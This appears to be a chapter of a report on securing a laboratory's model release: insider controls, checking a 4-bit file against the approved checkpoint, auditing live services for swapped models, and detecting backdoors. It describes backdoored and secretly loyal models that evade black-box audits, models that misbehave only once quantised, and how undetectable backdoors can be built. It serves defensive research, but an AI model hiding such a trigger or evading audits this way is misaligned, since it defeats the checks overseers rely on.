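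The larger drawback is probably slower research. At RAND's level 3, security personnel must review sensitive actions before staff can carry them out. Many existing tools for debugging and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, need full access to the weights and wouldn't meet RAND's restrictions. Losing these tools could weaken integrity, since Banerjee and Aarne expect such analysis to find some backdoors that ordinary tests miss. They also warn that the "productivity taxes" of many controls discourage companies from adopting them.

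Anthropic has been working in prototype high-security environments to measure this cost. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to move some model-serving systems into isolated environments in the near future, which suggests that isolation is easier for serving than for research.

A laboratory also needs a way to act quickly, for example to withdraw a harmful release at night when only one reviewer is available. RAND warns that systems with multi-person approval commonly have routes for urgent access, which are often less secure than the main route. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording each exception as a waiver, with its owner, reason and limits. The laboratory could make waivers expire after a few hours and have a second person review every action taken under them.

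Executives are harder to constrain because they can present unusual access as a business need and may control the careers of the people who review it. Separate accounts give little protection if a chief executive can order the log's administrators to delete an entry. The laboratory could automatically send a record of every override, along with the log's latest digest, to its board and its outside auditor. The chief executive could still force a release, but deleting the entry later would leave a mismatch that people outside the company could find.

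## Testing the weights that will ship

The reviewers tested the student's checkpoint from step 18,000 at 16 bits, but users will run a 4-bit file through a chat template and a serving program. The conversion to 4 bits, the template and the serving program can each change the model's answers, so the final tests have to use all three together.

The serving program alone can change a model's test scores substantially. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical 16-bit weights on six programs, with the same prompts and hardware, and always took the most likely token. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved 78.5% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark with the reference program and 61.9% with another. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points. Most differences were much smaller, and one 30-billion-parameter model's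 score on the same mathematics benchmark varied by less than a tenth of a point. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to default settings that alter the logits and to optimisations that change rounding. The laboratory should therefore record the serving program and its version with every test score.

A chat template can change the input even if nobody edits the template. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, had to hold the date in Llama's template constant to keep test runs comparable.

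### Comparing the release with the approved checkpoint

In the most detailed comparison, the laboratory feeds both versions a fixed set of prompts and the approved checkpoint's answers to them. At each token position, it computes the forward KL divergence, with the 16-bit checkpoint as the teacher and the 4-bit file as the student.

Both versions have to process the same stored text. If each generated its own answer, the positions after the first different token would no longer be comparable.

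Suppose quantisation lowers the logit of "mat" in the four-token example from 3 to 2.9 and raises that of "floor" from 2 to 2.1. The probability of "mat" falls from 65.7% to 61.8%, and the KL divergence at this position is 0.0037 nats. If the logit of "roof" rose from 1 to 3 instead, the divergence would be 0.272 nats. The laboratory should check the largest divergences as well as the average, because an average over many thousands of positions can hide a few large changes.

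KL divergence doesn't show whether the model still solves problems and refuses dangerous requests, so both versions also have to write answers of their own. Suppose that, out of *n* harmful requests, *b* change from refusal to compliance after quantisation and *c* change the other way. The shift in the compliance rate and its standard error are

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

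An ordinary significance test would be misleading here. A file would pass unless the test showed a difference, so a laboratory could pass almost any file by testing it on very few prompts. Kaya instead counts two versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within 5 percentage points of zero. Suppose 10% of the answers change, half in each direction, so the measured shift is zero. With 400 prompts, the interval is ±2.6 points and the file passes. With 100, it is ±5.2 points and the file fails, because so few prompts can't rule out a shift of 5 points.

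The laboratory has to set these tolerances before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to widen them until the release passes. It could base them on several conversions done in good faith with slightly different settings. The figures below are invented, and the last two rows each cover 1,000 requests.

| Check | Approved checkpoint `4be7` | Release `31d8` | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
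| Average KL divergence per token | | 0.021 nats | At most 0.03 | Pass |
| Highest average for any one prompt | | 0.11 nats | At most 0.2 | Pass |
| Mathematics | 71% | 70% | At most 2 points lower | Pass |
| Programming | 64% | 63% | At most 2 points lower | Pass |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 4.0% | 4.5% | Interval within ±2 points | Pass (−0.3 to +1.3) |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 3.0% | 6.0% | Interval within ±2 points | Fail (+1.9 to +4.1) |

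A lab that checked only the first four rows would ship a model that refuses twice as many harmless requests as the one its reviewers approved.

### What quantisation does to behaviour

Recent measurements suggest that even mild quantisation can change some of a model's answers. Kaya compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised versions, using the 8-bit versions as a baseline because they assigned almost the same probabilities to reference text as the originals. An automated judge still gave a different verdict on 3.0% to 10.1% of the 8-bit versions' replies, because a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different answer. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall rates stayed about the same. A single changed answer is therefore not evidence that quantisation has damaged a model.

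The table shows how much harmful or requested output changed in the 4-bit versions, in percentage points. In one test, the model had to continue from the first few words of a compliant reply. In the other, it gave free-form answers to jailbreak prompts.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a compliant start | −1.6 | +6.2 | 0.0 |
| Answering freely | +3.8 | −2.3 | −10.3 |

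Only the shifts of +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant. In the Llama test, 54 of 400 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 changed the other way, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

Kaya then changed the original weights by random amounts of the same overall size as the rounding errors. The shifts averaged close to zero, so the pattern of rounding errors seems to matter more than their size. With half the real rounding error, Llama's probabilities for reference text had hardly changed, but it already complied 5.8 points less often. One popular 4-bit format from llama.cpp shifted neither model, but another conversion with the same number of bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B. The laboratory therefore can't test one 4-bit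 version and assume the results hold for another.

The choice of judge also affects the result. In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was +19.4 points by human labels (95% interval +6.0 to +33.4) but +6.2 by the automated judge. Much of the disagreement was over replies that the test had cut off after 128 tokens, just as they began to comply. A laboratory should let replies finish and have people check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts.

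*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities. A basic 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B scored 67.3% on general knowledge, down from 71.6%, and complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive somebody, up from 42.7%. Compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but fell to 11.0% with AWQ, a more careful 4-bit method. Each of these safety tests used 300 prompts, so the rise to 19.0% is a difference of 13 answers and could be chance.

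The same basic method did far more damage to the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and the share of incoherent replies to unsafe requests rose from 3% to 42%. Compliance with those requests also rose, from 56.7% to 77.6%, although some of the increase may come from replies that repeat themselves without clearly refusing. A laboratory that used only multiple-choice tests, where the model just ranks given answers, would have missed this damage, because no score on the four such tests moved by much more than 5 points.

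### How much a tolerance can hide

A tolerance has to allow for the effects of quantisation, so a deliberate change with smaller effects can also pass. The 4-bit versions in Kaya's main comparison raised the loss on the original models' own answers by 0.038 to 0.144 nats per token. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports a KL divergence below 0.006 nats on ordinary conversations for test models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports 0.000015 nats on eight prompts for a model with edited weights and a backdoor. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but a limit loose enough for ordinary quantisation would probably also pass the models with the hidden loyalty and the one with the backdoor.

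Re-running the conversion makes it much harder for an edit to go undetected. The provenance record for `31d8` lists the approved checkpoint, the calibration data and the conversion program. A second engineer can run that program on a separate machine and hash the result. If the digest is also `31d8`, nobody has edited the file, even slightly, since the conversion.

If the conversion isn't exactly repeatable, the laboratory can compare the two files weight by weight. Legitimate differences occur where a value lies almost on the boundary between two steps. With steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.25 could become 0.2 on one machine and 0.3 on another, but not 0.6. The differences should therefore be few, scattered and one step in size. A jump of several steps, or a cluster of changes in one table of weights, would need an explanation. The stored scales have to match too, because doubling a scale doubles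 every weight in its block. An attacker could still move some borderline weights by one step, but this gives far less freedom than allowing small differences in the model's behaviour would.

The laboratory has to test how the 4-bit file behaves as well as check where it came from, because a successful re-run doesn't show that the file behaves well. Kaya cites earlier research in which models behaved harmlessly at full precision and misbehaved once quantised. If the approved checkpoint were such a model, converting it without tampering would still produce a file that misbehaves, and a re-run would reproduce that file exactly.

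### Testing a live service

Once the release is running, the laboratory can repeat its digest checks on the servers, but a customer who sees only the answers has to infer which model produced them.

Honest servers group requests and round numbers differently, so sending the same prompt twice and comparing the answers is not a reliable check of the weights. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model, run 1,000 times on the same prompt, gave 80 different answers even though it always chose the most likely token.

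Their own method allows for small numerical differences by controlling the randomness. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If the service uses an agreed random seed, a verifier with the reference weights can recreate those random numbers and work out which token should have won. With logits *ℓ*, random numbers *g* and temperature *T*, the score for a token *t*\* that the service wrote is

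$$\delta = \left(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\right) - \left(\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right)$$

where *t̂* is the token the verifier expected. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the random numbers for "mat" and "floor" are 0.1 and 1.2. Their totals are 3.1 and 3.2, so the verifier expects "floor". If the service wrote "mat", the score would be 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it wrote "idea", with a random number of 0.3 and a total of −0.7, the score would be 3.9, which rounding could hardly explain.

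On honest servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. For two models with 8 billion parameters, 100 to 500 tokens were usually enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the advertised 16-bit ones, with false alarms limited to 1%. Detecting lower precision in the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Detection was harder for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model when the verifier allowed for several kinds of hardware, and the basic score then couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

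If a service won't share its seed, a customer can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Otherwise, the verifier can measure how probable the answers are under the reference model. According to Karvonen and colleagues, detecting faults such as quantisation this way takes 5 to 10 times as much text, and a dishonest provider could adjust the temperature to hide the difference.

Other tests use only the text of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes getting one answer per prompt from the service and many from the reference model, then ranking the service's answer among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should be spread evenly if the service is running the reference model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that statistical tests become much weaker if the provider substitutes another model only some of the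 time. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the right model.

Legitimate differences in settings can also look like a swapped model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models produced output that deviated from that of the reference weights. Some of those providers may have run the correct model with a default system prompt or a penalty on repeated words, either of which changes the text.

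*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that tolerates such settings. A verifier computes how improbable each answer is under the reference model, compared with the model's own typical text. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. The test raises an alarm only if this count exceeds a threshold based on many legitimate configurations.

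With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 ordinary honest services. An audit took up to eight minutes on a GPU, and its requests cost less than 16 cents. The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of its answers. For these tests, the researchers mixed answers from real services with answers from local runs of the claimed model.

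| Model behind 10% of the answers | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

With short answers and the same allowance for honest settings, the rank-based test and another older test detected none of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. The table also shows that detection gets harder as the models become more alike. The previous release of the same model often went undetected, and doubling the number of requests didn't help in the last case with longer answers.

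The test is also a poor check on quantisation. Mei and colleagues counted some 4-bit versions as legitimate when they set the threshold, and services that ran 4-bit weights nearly always passed the test when the answers were short.

For the invented release, the reference model must be the 4-bit student itself, running on the same software. The laboratory controls its own servers, so it can use the shared-seed test. A text-only test would probably catch a service that swapped in a different family of models, but it would be unlikely to catch one that used a lightly edited copy of the student. If the edit has no effect until a rare phrase appears, every token could match on ordinary prompts, and the edited copy would then pass even the shared-seed test.

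### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Correct weights can still give wrong answers if the software around them fails. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults, which reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change to how the company distributed traffic then raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly.

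On 25 August, a faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault affected the step that picks the next token. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most likely one. If that happened after "The cat sat on the", "mat" would disappear and the probability of "floor" would rise from 24.2% to 70.5%. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

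Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure and reports no change to the weights, so comparing the weights' digests would presumably not have exposed them. The company's evaluations also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports varied between platforms and were hard to distinguish from normal feedback. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

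The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous testing seems the most important of these changes for the invented laboratory, because a fault can appear long after release. The laboratory would need to send about 370 test requests to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. It would have to spread them across many sessions, because requests from a single session might all reach the same healthy server.

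Comparing tokens with a reference could find such faults faster than benchmarks. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, 1% of the time, picked a random token from a short list of likely ones. Their basic score detected it easily in Llama 3.1 8B, but in the 30-billion-parameter model they needed a version that gave more weight to rare, large deviations.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

The tests described so far check for differences from the approved checkpoint. If poisoned data gave that checkpoint a backdoor, a 4-bit version made without tampering may well have the same backdoor and pass all of them. Finding the backdoor requires tests designed to detect it, and developers use four main kinds.

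Black-box tests use only the model's answers. An auditor can question the model, start its reply for it or have another AI system try many scenarios. Lamerton and Roger ran five such methods on models with a secret loyalty, making 30 attempts per method on each model. The methods never detected the loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it favoured, even if they knew when it would activate. When they knew whom it favoured, each method succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

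These methods raised no false alarms on ordinary models once people had checked the results by hand. An automated auditing agent did worse. With full knowledge of the loyalty, the agent elicited loyal behaviour in 40% of its audits of the smallest trained model, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits of the same model without the loyalty. Each figure comes from only 20 audits, but a laboratory clearly couldn't reject a release on that evidence.

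Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples of the training conversations could pick out poisoned ones, although it became less precise as poisoned conversations became rarer. This is another reason for the laboratory to keep the student's training answers.

An activation probe examines the model's hidden state *h*. A simple probe multiplies its entries by learned numbers *w* and adds them up:

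$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Researchers choose *w* and *b* so that *s* is high on examples of the behaviour they want to detect and low on others. According to Lamerton and Roger, earlier work found that simple probes can detect some models with planted backdoors, but it's unclear whether probes work on models trained to evade them.

A probe's alarms are also hard to use when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered answers and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a million requests would produce about one true alarm and 10,000 false ones.

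In trigger reconstruction, a program starts from a suspected unusual answer and searches for a short input that makes the model give it, whatever else the prompt contains. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, so the program can't try them all and must start with the most promising ones. It will also find harmless phrases that strongly affect the answer, such as a request to reply in French, and someone has to separate these from real triggers.

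The fourth kind of test compares a model's weights with those of an earlier version that the laboratory trusts. For the student, this could be the pretrained model it started from. The laboratory subtracts one set of weights from the other and looks for changes that don't fit the general pattern. In Tanveer's experiment, this comparison revealed a large outlier in the backdoored model whose answers to eight prompts had hardly changed. The student is harder to check because distillation changes weights throughout the network, which could hide a small edit. Comparing checkpoints from just before and after the suspected edit would leave fewer legitimate changes to search through.

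Tanveer combined several of these techniques in a scanner and tried it on 22 files:

| | Labelled "backdoored" | Labelled "suspicious" | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 files with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean files | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If only the first label counts as an alarm, the scanner caught four of the five backdoors and raised no false alarms, though with only 17 clean files, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 16%. If "suspicious" also counts, it flagged every clean file. The scanner can therefore help investigators decide which files to examine first, but its results aren't enough to approve a release. Tanveer used these files during development, so it could do worse on new ones.

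### Triggers that random tests don't reach

If a behaviour appears in a fraction *p* of all prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one prompt in a million triggers a behaviour, 10,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of triggering it at least once. A million prompts raise the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3 million. If 10,000 random prompts produce no bad answer, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 3,300.

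Generating 3 million answers of 500 tokens each would take the student 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 5% of what its distillation took. Recognising the bad answer is harder. An automated judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000 would leave people with 3,000 to read, and the judge might miss a subtle effect, such as a small flaw in a computer program.

The calculation also assumes that the trigger occurs in the prompts by chance. A service with 10 million requests a day would receive a one-in-a-million trigger about ten times daily, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would choose something far rarer. No realistic number of random prompts would include a long phrase that nobody types by accident. Testers can improve their chances by guessing what an attacker might use, such as dates or the names of companies or politicians. The secret-loyalty audits suggest that their success depends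 heavily on guessing right.

### What has been proved

Better tools might succeed where these audits and scanners failed. However, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that certain networks can contain a backdoor that no inspection of the finished weights can reliably detect, however much computing power the inspector has.

The result applies to networks with a fixed random first layer and strict limits on how much the later layers may stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. The result also concerns a special kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Bogdanov and colleagues claim that nobody can detect this backdoor, and that claim doesn't depend on cryptography. They need a standard cryptographic assumption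 for a separate claim, that nobody without the secret can find such inputs in a reasonable time.

They also summarise earlier proofs, which rule out detection only by programs that run in a reasonable time:

| Proof | What the tester can see | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Machine-learning models in general | One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse |
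| 2022, white-box | All the weights | Networks with one hidden layer | Certain mathematical problems are hard |
| 2024 | All the weights | Some neural networks and language models of an unusual design | A powerful way of scrambling programs exists |
| 2026 | All the weights | Deep networks with the restrictions above | Nothing, for the claim that nobody can detect the backdoor |

The first row matters most for the student. If one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, no practical black-box test is guaranteed to find every backdoor. The proofs about visible weights don't cover a normally trained transformer, and the 2024 construction is far too inefficient for practical use. These results therefore don't explain why today's scanners perform poorly or show that a backdoor in the student would be impossible to find.

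All four proofs concern tests of the finished model. A laboratory could still catch the culprit through a log entry or a failed replay.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a further defence called AI control, which is meant to block a model's harmful actions while it runs, since people may never be certain that the model is clean. The hypothetical laboratory could monitor the student this way on its own servers, but not on the laptops and phones of people who download the 4-bit file.
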